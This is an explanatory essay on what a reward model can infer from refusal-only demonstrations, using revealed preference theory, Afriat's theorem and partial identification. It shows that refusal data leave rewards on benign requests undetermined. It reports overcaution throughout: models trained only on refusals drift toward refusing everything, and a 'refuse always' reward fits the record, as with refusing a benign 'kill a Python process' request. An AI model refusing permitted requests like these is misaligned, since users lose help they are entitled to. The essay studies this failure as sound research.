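# What a reward model can learn about values from refusals alone

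## What is a reward model asked to learn from demonstrations?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the responses of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes a request and a candidate response and returns a number, and a higher number means a better response. Developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, so mistakes in the scoring tend to end up in the chatbot. Nobody knows how to write the scoring rule by hand, so the network has to infer it from examples of what people chose.

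Some demonstrations are refusals, such as a response that declines to help with a burglary. A reward model can infer from these that refusing was the right choice in those cases. It is much less clear what it can infer about the reasons for refusing, or about requests that the demonstrations don't include. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s. They use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from their choices, and partial identification to determine what can be concluded when the data rule out some explanations but leave several possible. Both apply to refusals with little change.

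### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

A reward function *r* is any rule that assigns a number, *r(x, y)*, to each pair of a request *x* and a response *y*. A reward model is a trained network whose output estimates such a function. The distinction matters because there are infinitely many reward functions, but training produces only one network.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem in which everything is known in advance except the reward, which has to come from data. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the new state is the text with that token added. For refusals, it is simpler to treat the whole response as a single action.

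The two main kinds of data are demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. A demonstration is a request paired with the response that a demonstrator chose to give. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator marks the better of two responses to the same request. In the standard pipeline, as Rawat (2026) describes it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, developers first fine-tune the language model to imitate demonstrations, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally adjust the language model to score well under the reward model without drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The reward model is not trained on demonstrations in this pipeline, but they are still evidence about the reward, and inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward from them.

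Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both kinds of data into one frame. Each is a choice from a menu, the set of responses that the person could have given. In a comparison the menu is explicit and has two items on it. In a demonstration it is implicit, and contains everything the demonstrator might have written instead. If the person picks the best item available, call it *y\**, then the choice puts a constraint on the reward function:

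*r(x, y\*) ≥ r(x, y)* for every response *y* on the menu.

A comparison therefore yields one inequality, and a demonstration yields one for each alternative that the demonstrator passed over. But nobody observes the implicit menu of alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can make the inference worse. For example, if a contractor's instructions allow only a stock refusal or full compliance, a refusal is no evidence that a careful partial answer would have been worse, because a partial answer was never on the menu.

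People also make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues allow for this with a model in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. The inequality above is the special case in which they never make mistakes. That case is enough here, because the problem with refusals would remain even if every demonstrator were perfect.

### Too few examples, or the wrong kind

Data might fail to settle a question for two reasons. The sample may be too small, which is an estimation problem that more data will help solve. Or no amount of that kind of data could settle the question, which is an identification problem. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes statistical inference as the "how" of learning from data and identification as the "what".

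In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans formally distinguished identification problems from problems caused by finite samples. As Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Koopmans imagined knowing the exact probability distribution that the observations come from, which no finite sample could reveal, and treated whatever was still undetermined as an identification problem.

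Manski's own example is missing survey answers. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, 800 reply, and half of those say yes. That is 400 people in favour, plus anywhere from none to all of the 200 who didn't reply, so the share in favour among the 1,000 is between 40% and 60%. If the pollster asks a million people and gets the same reply rate and split, the sampling error almost disappears, but the range is still 40% to 60%.

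The pollster can rule out 70% but can't settle on a single figure. Economists call this partial identification, and they call the range of answers still possible the identified set. To shrink that range, the pollster could assume that the silent 200 think like the other 800, which gives an answer of 50%, though Manski regards assumptions of that sort as rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Or the pollster could visit the people who didn't answer. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, makes the general point that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can ease an identification problem.

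Reward learning has the same difficulty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that two reward functions may lead an expert to behave identically, in which case no number of expert demonstrations can tell them apart. The identified set here contains every reward function that would fit even unlimited data of this kind under the stated assumptions.

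Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding ten points to the score of every possible response to a request doesn't change the ranking of the responses, so a chatbot that picks the top-scoring one will behave the same way. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether the intended use can tolerate a given ambiguity. The dangerous case is when two reward functions agree on all the training data but give the highest score to different responses to the next user.

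### Where refusal-only data occur

Refusal-only data are demonstrations or comparisons in which the chosen response is always a refusal. They can be part of a larger collection. For example, the preference data that Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) built for *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* include 10,000 refusal-only pairs on harmful prompts, each ranking a refusal above a harmful completion, and 10,000 pairs on benign prompts, in which the preferred response is a helpful answer.

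The safety portion of a fine-tuning set is the most common place to look for a demonstrator's values. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three safety datasets for the smaller of its two reasoning models. They supply 89,642 of 2,268,468 prompts, or about 4%. Another language model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the example responses to these safety prompts, so the demonstrator whose values one might hope to recover was not a person.

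Even that 4% is mixed, because WildGuardMix, one of the three datasets, also includes benign prompts, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as harmless requests. A purer collection requires deliberate sorting. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) extracts more than 100,000 safety examples with "refusal-type completions" from the Tülu 3 mixture, an older open collection of over 939,000 examples.

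Developers do not normally train on refusals alone, for good reason. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes training a small Brazilian Portuguese model on refusals mixed with helpful answers to benign requests, so that it would not become "a blind refuser", and adding general data to keep it broadly useful. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones by default, and an all-safety set as a stress test. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on harmful prompts alone with training on an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts. Zbib and colleagues trained models on refusals alone as a diagnostic, and the models moved towards refusing everything.

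Training on refusals alone is therefore a limiting case. It isolates what the refusals contribute before any helpful example corrects them, and does not describe how companies build chatbots.

It still has some bearing on mixed data, because a training set can be balanced overall and contain only refusals on some subjects. If every example that mentions locks is a refusal, two million examples of algebra and Python don't make the data on locks less one-sided unless we assume some connection between algebra and locks. Whether a real training set has this problem depends on how well its helpful examples cover requests similar to the harmful ones, which the overall ratio of safety data to general data doesn't show.

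### Four requests and three responses

Four requests are enough to show the whole problem. H1 and H2 are harmful, and B1 and B2 are benign. The demonstrator has dealt only with H1 and H2.

| Label | Request | Demonstrated response |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | How to pick a neighbour's lock | Refusal |
| H2 | Write a threat to a colleague | Refusal |
| B1 | How to open one's own shed after losing the key | None |
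| B2 | How to kill a Python process | None |

B1 is benign but requires much the same knowledge as H1. The difference is whose lock it is. B2 is also benign, since to "kill" a process is to stop a running program, but the word sounds violent. The request comes from *XSTest* (2023), a suite of test prompts for catching models that refuse too readily, which lists it under homonyms, along with "blow up a balloon".

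The menu for each request has three responses: refuse, help in part, or answer in full. Partial help with H1 might be explaining how locks work in general but not how to defeat one. For H2, it might be drafting a firm but civil complaint.

Four requests with three responses each make twelve rewards, and a reward function is any way of filling in those twelve numbers. If the demonstrator really had all three responses available and chose the best, the two refusals establish four things:

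- *r(H1, refuse) ≥ r(H1, help in part)*
- *r(H1, refuse) ≥ r(H1, answer in full)*
- *r(H2, refuse) ≥ r(H2, help in part)*
- *r(H2, refuse) ≥ r(H2, answer in full)*

Comparisons would provide less information. If an annotator saw only a refusal and a full answer to each harmful request, and preferred the refusal both times, those choices would supply the second and fourth inequalities but would not show how partial help ranks.

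Six of the twelve numbers appear in this list, but the six that belong to B1 and B2 do not. No inequality compares H1 with H2, so the list doesn't show which of the two requests the demonstrator thought worse. It also doesn't show how strongly the demonstrator felt about either request, because "at least as good" could mean a slight preference, horror at the alternative, or indifference.

It helps to have a name for the quantity at stake. The refusal margin of a request is the reward of refusing it minus the reward of answering it, here in full:

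*m(x) = r(x, refuse) − r(x, answer in full)*

A positive margin favours refusal and a negative one favours the answer. The record requires *m(H1)* and *m(H2)* to be zero or more but does not restrict *m(B1)* or *m(B2)*. Preference data has an equivalent limit. According to Rawat, comparisons identify differences in reward only on the requests and responses they cover, which are called the support of the data.

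If the demonstrator refuses another hundred thousand requests for help with burglary and intimidation, a network trained on the larger set will be better at recognising H1 when it is misspelled or presented as a scene from a novel. This improves estimation, but none of the new inequalities contains a reward for B1 or B2, so the identification problem is unchanged.

Inferring anything about the benign requests from this record requires assuming a link between them and the harmful ones. The obvious candidate is that similar requests deserve similar treatment, but B1 resembles H1 in technique and differs greatly in who gets hurt. Two refusals are not enough to determine which of these similarities the demonstrator cared about. A reward model will still return a score for B1, because a network returns a number for any input.

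A demonstrator could refuse, help in part or answer in full when given H1 and H2, and refused both times. What must be true of the rewards for H1 and H2 in every reward function that makes those two refusals best choices? Is the refusal margin's sign the same in all of these functions for B1, or for B2? Which values could have led someone to make these two choices?

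## Can a test of consistency reveal anything when every choice is a refusal?

Before inferring what someone prefers, economists often check whether stable preferences could have produced the person's choices. They can test this using revealed preference theory, by looking for choices that contradict each other. A demonstrator who refuses every request passes, because no refusal contradicts an earlier one. How informative this result is depends on whether the demonstrator could have failed.

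### From Samuelson to Varian

Paul Samuelson started the subject in 1938 by observing that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they like it at least as much. His rule, now called the weak axiom, forbids them to reverse that choice later. According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), Samuelson thought this rule was enough to recover a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to baskets the shopper likes more. With three or more goods it isn't enough, because preferences can form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) without directly reversing any pair. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which extends the rule to chains of choices of any length.

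Houthakker assumed a complete demand function, which gives the shopper's purchase at every possible price. Real records are finite lists of purchases. Afriat worked with such lists in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), and in 1982 Hal Varian restated Afriat's condition as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Unlike the strong axiom, GARP lets a shopper be indifferent between baskets that cost the same.

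Economists write *pₜ* for the prices on occasion *t* and *xₜ* for the basket bought then (so *x* is a basket here, not a request). The shopper spends *pₜ·xₜ*, the sum of each price times the quantity bought.

- Buying *xₜ* directly reveals a preference for it over *xₛ* if *xₛ* was affordable at the time: *pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ*.
- The preference is strict if *xₛ* would have cost less: *pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ*.
- The purchases satisfy GARP if no chain of revealed preferences returns to its starting point with a strict preference somewhere along the way.

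Here is a shopper who fails, buying nothing but coffee and tea:

| Month | Coffee price | Tea price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | £1 | £2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | £10 | £8 |
| July | £2 | £1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | £10 | £8 |

The shopper buys more of whichever drink is more expensive. In both June and July, they could have bought the other month's basket and had £2 left, so each basket is strictly preferred to the other. GARP rules out this two-step cycle.

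If the shopper had bought these baskets in the opposite months, the basket bought each month would have cost £8 and the other £10. Neither purchase would then reveal a preference over the other basket, so the shopper would pass the consistency test.

### Afriat's theorem and the assumption it needs

A utility function rationalizes a record of purchases if every basket bought comes out as a best affordable one. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes it. Both of these are equivalent to the existence of a number *uₜ* and a positive number *λₜ* for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

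*uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)*.

Here *uₜ* is the utility of the basket bought on occasion *t*, and *λₜ* is roughly what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time. The term *pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)* is the extra cost of the other basket at that day's prices. The inequality therefore means that the other basket's utility can exceed *uₜ* by at most this extra cost multiplied by *λₜ*. If the other basket was cheaper, the extra cost is negative, so that basket must be worse.

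For the coffee and tea drinker the two inequalities are:

- *u_July ≤ u_June − 2λ_June*
- *u_June ≤ u_July − 2λ_July*

Adding them and cancelling the utilities leaves *0 ≤ −2(λ_June + λ_July)*, which no positive numbers satisfy.

When the inequalities have a solution, it gives a working utility function, in which the utility of any basket *x* is the smallest value of *uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)* over all the recorded purchases. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into this function. If no purchase reveals anything about another, as when the two baskets swap months, a suitable choice of the *λ*s can put the utilities in any order.

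The theorem also needs an assumption about the shopper. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function rationalizes every possible record. If the shopper doesn't care what they drink, every basket is equally good, and buying the more expensive drink each month is not inconsistent.

Afriat's theorem excludes this shopper by assuming that every basket has another close to it that the shopper strictly prefers. For ordinary goods, this holds if the shopper always prefers more. All the strict preferences in GARP come from this assumption. July's basket would have left £2 unspent in June, which the shopper could have used to get something better. June's basket was the best they could afford, so it must be strictly better than July's. Without the assumption, the unspent £2 would not show that the shopper strictly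 preferred June's basket.

### The same basket every time

Suppose now that the shopper buys 3 coffees and 3 teas in both months, for £9 each time. Then *xₛ − xₜ* is zero for every pair of purchases, whatever the prices, and the inequality shrinks to

*uₛ ≤ uₜ*.

The inequality *uₛ ≤ uₜ* holds for every pair in both directions, so all the *uₜ* are equal. The *λₜ* have dropped out, so they can be any positive numbers. A solution therefore always exists, and the shopper could repeat the purchase for two thousand months, at any prices, and still pass.

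Each purchase reveals only that the basket is at least as good as itself. Violating GARP requires a cycle with a strict preference, and there is none here because the basket never costs less than itself.

The free *λ*s still matter for baskets the shopper never bought. If the common utility is set to zero, the function built from these two purchases gives a basket of *c* coffees and *d* teas the smaller of two numbers, *λ_June(c + 2d − 9)* and *λ_July(2c + d − 9)*. Take a basket of 6 coffees and 2 teas and another of 2 coffees and 6 teas, both too expensive in either month:

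| Choice of *λ*s | Utility of 6 coffee, 2 tea | Utility of 2 coffee, 6 tea |
|---|---|---|
| *λ_June* = 2, *λ_July* = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *λ_June* = 1, *λ_July* = 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both utility functions fit the record perfectly, and they disagree about which drink to stock up on.

### From baskets to responses

The theorem doesn't apply directly to refusals, because they involve no prices or budgets. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extends it to options and menus of any kind. In this version, choosing an option means only that the chooser likes it at least as much as anything else on the menu, so once again someone indifferent between all options could have made any choices. To make the test as demanding as possible, we assume for now that the demonstrator strictly preferred each chosen response to the ones passed over.

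The refusals of H1 (the neighbour's lock) and H2 (the threat to a colleague) were each chosen from a menu of three responses. Whether these refusals could form a cycle depends on what counts as the same option.

One could treat refusal as a single option that appears on both menus, while keeping the answers about locks and the answers about threats as separate options. If we draw an arrow from each chosen option to each one passed over, we get four arrows, all pointing away from refusal. A cycle would need an arrow back into refusal, which would appear only if the demonstrator chose something else while refusal was available. That never happens in refusal-only data, so more refused requests would only add more arrows pointing away from refusal.

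If we also treated "answer in full" as one option, whatever the request, the drawing would still be a star, but we would be settling a question that the demonstrator never faced. Answering in full would have a single rank below refusing, so the labels alone would imply that refusing is also better for B1, the person locked out of their own shed.

A reward function, though, scores each pair of request and response. Refusing H1 and refusing H2 are then different options, and no option appears on more than one menu. The drawing splits into two unconnected stars, so no cycle can form.

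In this case the demonstrator passes the test whatever they choose. One who refused to discuss the lock but wrote the threat would pass, and so would one who picked responses by rolling a die. To fail, the demonstrator would have to face the same request at least twice and give contradictory responses, such as refusing H1 on Monday and answering it in full on Tuesday from the same menu. Even then, the choices contradict each other only if they are read as strict preferences, because someone indifferent between the two responses could give either.

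### What the refusals do establish

Passing the test is uninformative when every choice is a refusal, but each refusal still implies that no other option on its menu was preferred to refusing. How much this reveals depends on what the other options were.

If the menu for H1 contained only a refusal and full instructions for picking the lock, refusing would show only that the demonstrator ranked the instructions no higher than a refusal, which is to be expected. If the menu also included explaining in general terms how locks work, asking whose door it is, and suggesting a locksmith, a demonstrator who still refused would have ranked even the locksmith suggestion no higher than refusing, and would look much more cautious. That inference holds only if the demonstrator could really have chosen the extra responses.

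When every choice is a refusal, longer menus only add to the options revealed to be worse than refusing. By contrast, Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe how economists use purchases to narrow down which baskets a shopper likes exactly as much as a given basket. The equally good baskets must lie between those revealed to be better and those revealed to be worse, and more purchases at varied prices can shrink that gap from both sides.

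If we apply this to refusal, the group of responses ranked no higher than refusal grows each time the demonstrator passes over something new. The group ranked at least as high contains only refusal itself. The demonstrator never chooses another response over refusing, so the data can't show that any response is better than a refusal. The data also don't rank the rejected responses against each other, so they can't show whether general facts about locks are better or worse than a firm but civil letter to the colleague.

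### An order that a refusal can violate

Shoppers can fail the consistency test because economists assume that more is better. Nishimura and colleagues let the analyst assume a different order, suited to the options. They call it a dominance relation and interpret it as a ranking that everyone accepts, though it may leave many pairs unranked. In one of their examples, a money lottery dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some amount a better chance.

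A preference must now both explain the choices and agree with the order. Being indifferent between all options no longer qualifies, because an option that dominates another must rank strictly above it. In a counterpart to Afriat's theorem, Nishimura and colleagues prove that a suitable preference exists if and only if no chain of revealed preferences and dominance comparisons leads from one option to another that strictly dominates it.

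In a natural order for chatbot responses, one response dominates another if it is more helpful and equally harmful. This order does not rank responses that differ in harm.

Nishimura and colleagues' procedure first checks whether any chosen option was dominated by something else on its own menu, then looks for cycles across several menus. If refusal is treated as one option and every choice is a refusal, the search for cycles is unnecessary. Every revealed preference is for refusal over another response, so any cycle must go from refusal to a response the demonstrator passed over and then return to refusal through dominance comparisons alone. If any of those comparisons is strict, that response dominated refusal, and the first check would have caught this on the menu where the response appeared.

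For B2, the question about killing a Python process, all three responses are harmless and the full answer is the most helpful, so it dominates refusal. A demonstrator who refuses B2 therefore fails the test on that choice alone, even if no other choice contradicts it.

For H1, full instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so the order ranks neither above the other, and refusing passes the test. But if the partial answer, which explains how locks work in general, is exactly as harmless as a refusal, then it dominates refusal, and a demonstrator who refused H1 also fails the test.

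Such a failure could have several explanations. The demonstrator may put no value on being helpful, they may think that even general facts about locks are slightly harmful, or the partial answer may never have been on the menu. The failure shows that the choice, the menu and the order don't all fit together, but not which of them to give up.

A weakness of applying the consistency test to refusals is that the analyst must first decide which responses are equally harmful. Few people would dispute that a shopper prefers more coffee to less, but people disagree a great deal about which answers are harmful. Those judgments are also a large part of what the reward model was supposed to learn from the demonstrator.

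### How easy is the test to pass?

Economists have the same worry when they test whether shoppers' choices are consistent, since passing is weak evidence if almost anyone would have passed. In 1987 Bronars suggested calculating how often a person choosing at random from the same budgets would violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Crawford and De Rock describe this benchmark as still the most popular.

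Reinhard Selten's related measure, the area, is the share of all possible sets of choices that would pass the test. An area of 1 means failure is impossible. Selten proposed judging a theory by its pass rate minus its area, so a theory that fits every possible set of choices gets no credit for fitting the observed ones.

The coffee and tea budgets make a poor test by this standard. With £10 to spend each month, a shopper violates GARP only if June's basket was affordable in July and July's was affordable in June. A third of each month's possible baskets were affordable in the other month, so someone choosing at random violates GARP one time in nine, which gives an area of about 0.89.

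The same calculation works for menus, if each request and response is its own option:

| Requests | Order imposed | Possible sets of choices | Sets that pass | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | None | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| H1, H2, B1, B2 | More help is better, harm held equal | 81 | 9 | 0.11 |

The bottom row shows which responses pass if all responses to a benign request are equally harmless and no two responses to the same harmful request are equally harmless. Only the full answers to B1 and B2 then pass, while any response to H1 or H2 passes.

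A demonstrator who always refuses scores zero on the two harmful requests alone, because the pass rate and the area are both 1. When all four requests are included and the order is imposed, refusing everything fails the test and scores −0.11, while refusing H1 and H2 but answering B1 and B2 in full scores 0.89. Under these assumptions, imposing the order without adding the benign requests would change nothing, because every response to H1 and H2 would still be allowed.

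Because nobody shops at random, some economists prefer to simulate shoppers by drawing from choices that people actually made. This benchmark is useless for refusal-only data, because the pool contains only refusals and the simulated demonstrator therefore always refuses too.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that richer shopping choices make the test easier to pass, even though there are more ways to slip up. With two budgets and two goods, the area (the share of possible choices that pass) is 40/49, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises it to about 0.95.

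Their theorem covers any fixed number of purchases *T* as the number of goods *K* grows. It requires relative prices to stay within fixed bounds and to keep varying across goods. The area then satisfies

*A_K ≥ 1 − C_T exp(−c₁K)*,

where *C_T* is the number of possible cycles among the purchases and *c₁* is a positive constant. Adding goods therefore makes the share of choices that fail shrink at least exponentially fast.

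The reason is that a cycle requires each basket to have been affordable when the shopper bought the one before. On at least one of these steps, prices averaged across all goods are too high for that, so the basket is affordable only if the shopper spent heavily on the goods that happened to be cheap. This is common with two goods, but with a hundred, a random basket spreads the money so thinly that it hardly ever happens, much as a hundred coin tosses hardly ever produce ninety heads.

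The effect is large even for short shopping lists. Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation matched to grocery purchases in Denver. With ten purchases, the area passed 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at eleven. With fifty purchases, it still reached 0.95 by twenty goods.

Extra assumptions helped more than extra purchases. With 24 goods and ten purchases, the area was 0.9996, so almost everyone would pass. Crawford and Tian then assumed that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that a shopper's ranking within each group doesn't depend on what they buy from the other groups. With these assumptions, the area was at most 0.07.

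The theorem is about budgets and prices, and it doesn't carry over directly to menus of responses. A demonstrator who always refuses would pass the test however many goods there were. But the simulations suggest that when there are many options, a test gets its content largely from assumptions about how choices in one place relate to choices in another. A record of refusals on separate requests contains no such assumption unless someone adds one.

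### Consistency tests on language models

Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on language models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes giving models made-up budgets, measuring how far their choices depart from GARP, and using the result to evaluate or train them. The method is appealing because nobody has to label the right answers.

One measure Andrews considers, Afriat's efficiency index, shows how far every budget would have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. The coffee and tea drinker scores 0.8, because the cycle disappears once each £10 budget drops to £8. In 2023 experiments that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on choices involving risk, time, food and other people's payoffs. Those experiments used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

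*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) uses menus instead of budgets. It tests whether a random mixture of fixed rankings could explain the choices GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash made from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. DeepSeek's choices came closer to fitting such a mixture. Each watch appears in many menus with different alternatives, so the choices have many chances to conflict.

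Rawat cautions that results like these vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and recommends treating them as diagnostics rather than as evidence that a model has a stable utility function. Andrews says that consistency doesn't restrict which objective a model pursues, and offers the penalty for inconsistency as a complement to other training signals. It couldn't replace them, because if refusal were an option on every menu, a model that always refused would be perfectly consistent, and the penalty would do nothing to make it more helpful.

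## Which reward functions fit a record of refusals?

A demonstrator who refuses everything is always consistent, so at least one reward function fits the refusals of H1 (the neighbour's lock) and H2 (the threat to a colleague). Infinitely many functions fit, and under all of them no available response to H1 or H2 gets a higher reward than refusing. The rewards they assign to everything else can differ, including the rewards for possible replies to someone who has lost the key to their own shed.

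### From a single answer to a set

Economists have been reporting sets of possible answers since at least 1934. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, traces the practice to Ragnar Frisch, who wanted to find the slope of the line relating two quantities that he could measure only with error. Under his assumptions about the errors, the true slope had to lie between two limits he could calculate from the data, but the data didn't favour any value between those limits over another.

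An identified set may be larger than necessary because it is hard to work out everything the data and assumptions imply. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call the set sharp if every value in it is compatible with both the data and the assumptions. The pollster's range of 40% to 60% is sharp because the 200 silent people could have answered in a way that produced any number of supporters in that range.

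In inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour. When Ng and Russell formally introduced the field in 2000, they already recognised that many rewards fit the same behaviour, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Ng and Russell also worked out which rewards fit a perfect expert whose reward depends only on the state. Later researchers proposed many rules for picking one reward from the set. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) recounts that Metelli and others suggested in 2021 that algorithms should estimate the whole set and leave the choice for later.

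The same three researchers give a compact definition in a later paper, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025). A reward function *r* is feasible if

*J(expert; r) = J\*(r)*,

where the left side is the total score the expert can expect under *r*, and the right side is the highest expected score that any behaviour could achieve. In other words, if *r* were what the expert cared about, the expert could not have done better.

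When each request gets a single response, this reduces to the four inequalities from H1 and H2. The identified set contains every list of twelve rewards that satisfies them, and the rewards for B1 (the shed) and B2 (the Python process) can be any numbers. The set is also sharp, because a demonstrator who maximised any reward function in it and settled ties by refusing would have produced exactly these two refusals.

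### Counting the rankings that remain

An infinite set is hard to picture, but the number of possible rankings is finite. If a reward function gives the three responses to a request three different scores, it ranks them in one of six orders. Four requests therefore allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. Refusal comes first in two of the six orders, so the refusals of H1 and H2 leave

2 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 144.

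All 36 combinations of orders for B1 and B2 remain. If the demonstrator could only have refused or answered in full, even more combinations would remain overall. Three of the six orders put refusal above a full answer, so the total would be 3 × 3 × 6 × 6 = 324.

Most people would want a chatbot to refuse H1 and H2 and answer B1 and B2 in full. Of the 144 combinations, 16 rank those responses first, and another 16 rank refusal first for all four requests. The other 112 rank some other pair of responses first for B1 and B2, such as helping the shed owner and refusing the programmer.

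These counts show how many combinations remain, not how probable they are. Dividing 16 by 144 gives a one-in-nine chance that the demonstrator had sensible values only if every ranking is equally likely, and two refusals are no evidence of that. The proportions also depend on how the analyst divides up the menu. Refusal comes first for B1 in a third of the 144 combinations, but if the analyst splits partial help into "suggest a locksmith" and "explain how locks work", it comes first in only a quarter of the combinations, even though the demonstrator's behavior hasn't changed.

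### Six reward functions that fit

It is easier to see what the disagreement means by giving some of the fitting reward functions a plain description. All six of these fit the refusals of H1 and H2:

| Reward function | What scores well | B1: own shed | B2: Python process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Every response equally | Any response | Any response |
| Refuse always | Refusing | Refuse | Refuse |
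| Avoid harm | Helping, unless it hurts someone | Answer in full | Answer in full |
| Avoid alarming words | Refusing if the request sounds sinister, otherwise helping | Answer in full | Refuse |
| Prefer short replies | Using as few words as possible | Refuse | Answer in full, if one command is enough |
| Avoid blame for the provider | Helping, unless it could embarrass the company | Help in part | Answer in full |

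Some rows fit only under extra conditions. "Prefer short replies" fits only if the refusals of H1 and H2 were shorter than every other available response. "Avoid harm" and "avoid blame" fit only if even partial help with H1 and H2 carried some harm or some risk of blame, respectively, since otherwise partial help would have scored higher than refusing.

In this table, the refusal margins of B1 and B2 take every combination of signs. Both are positive under "refuse always" and both are negative under "avoid harm". Under "avoid alarming words", the margin is negative for the shed and positive for the Python process, and "prefer short replies" reverses these signs. A reward model that fits the refusals perfectly could therefore get both benign requests right, both wrong, or either one wrong.

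Algorithms have to guard against indifference, because a chatbot trained on a constant reward would have no reason to refuse even H1. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a constant reward satisfies all the constraints that define their feasible set, so a program that imposes only those constraints may return it.

One way to exclude indifference is to assume, as Skalse and colleagues do when they analyse optimal behaviour, that the expert takes every best action at least some of the time. An unlimited run of refusals would then show that refusing is strictly best, because an indifferent demonstrator would eventually have written the threat. However, "refuse always" and "avoid alarming words" would both still fit the record.

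Assuming that the demonstrator wanted to avoid harm would narrow the set a great deal, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose the reward is

*r(x, y) = help(x, y) − w · harm(x, y)*,

where *w* is the unknown weight on harm. Let refusing, helping in part and answering in full score 0, 1 and 2 for help. For H1 and H2, let them also score 0, 1 and 2 for harm. Refusing is then worth 0 and answering in full is worth 2 − 2*w*, so the two refusals imply that *w* is at least 1. They put no upper limit on it.

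For B2, the full answer scores best whatever the weight, because stopping a Python process harms nobody. B1 is less clear if there is a small chance that the shed belongs to someone else. If the full answer scores 0.2 for harm and partial help scores 0.1, the full answer is worth 2 − 0.2*w*, which is better than refusing only if *w* is below 10. A demonstrator with a weight of 5 would help with B1 and one with a weight of 20 would not, but both would refuse H1 and H2.

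Tamer borrows the phrase "buying information with assumptions" for this kind of trade. The formula reduced twelve unknown numbers to one and settled one of the two benign requests, but the conclusion now depends on the formula and on whoever supplied the scores for help and harm.

Another way to get a single answer is to choose the simplest reward function that fits the record. Manski objects to this practice in science generally, and knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Refusals pose a problem for anyone who does prefer simpler hypotheses, because "refuse always" fits the record and is about as simple as a reward function can be.

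### Which ambiguity can a chatbot tolerate?

Skalse and colleagues have a precise way to tell which of these disagreements matter in practice. They treat a source of data as a function *f* that turns a reward function into observations. They group reward functions that produce the same observations and call the resulting division the invariance partition of *f*.

A use of the reward is another function, *g*, which turns a reward function into whatever the user needs, such as a choice of response. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if, for every pair of reward functions,

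*f(r₁) = f(r₂)* implies *g(r₁) = g(r₂)*.

This means that any reward function that matches the true one on the data will do the job equally well.

A chatbot that gives the best-scoring response depends only on which response ranks first for each of the four requests, so *g* is that list of four responses. If a demonstrator had responded to all four requests, always choosing the best response, the data would be the same list. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible lists, and each fits 16 of the 1,296 combinations of rankings. Those 16 differ only in how they order the responses the demonstrator didn't choose, such as whether partial help with H1 is better or worse than full instructions. That order doesn't affect which responses the chatbot gives, so the chatbot tolerates the ambiguity.

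The actual demonstrator dealt only with H1 and H2, so there are nine possible records, each fitting 144 combinations. The 144 that fit two refusals include all nine possible pairs of best responses to B1 and B2. A chatbot could therefore behave in nine different ways depending on which combination it learned, which is unacceptable.

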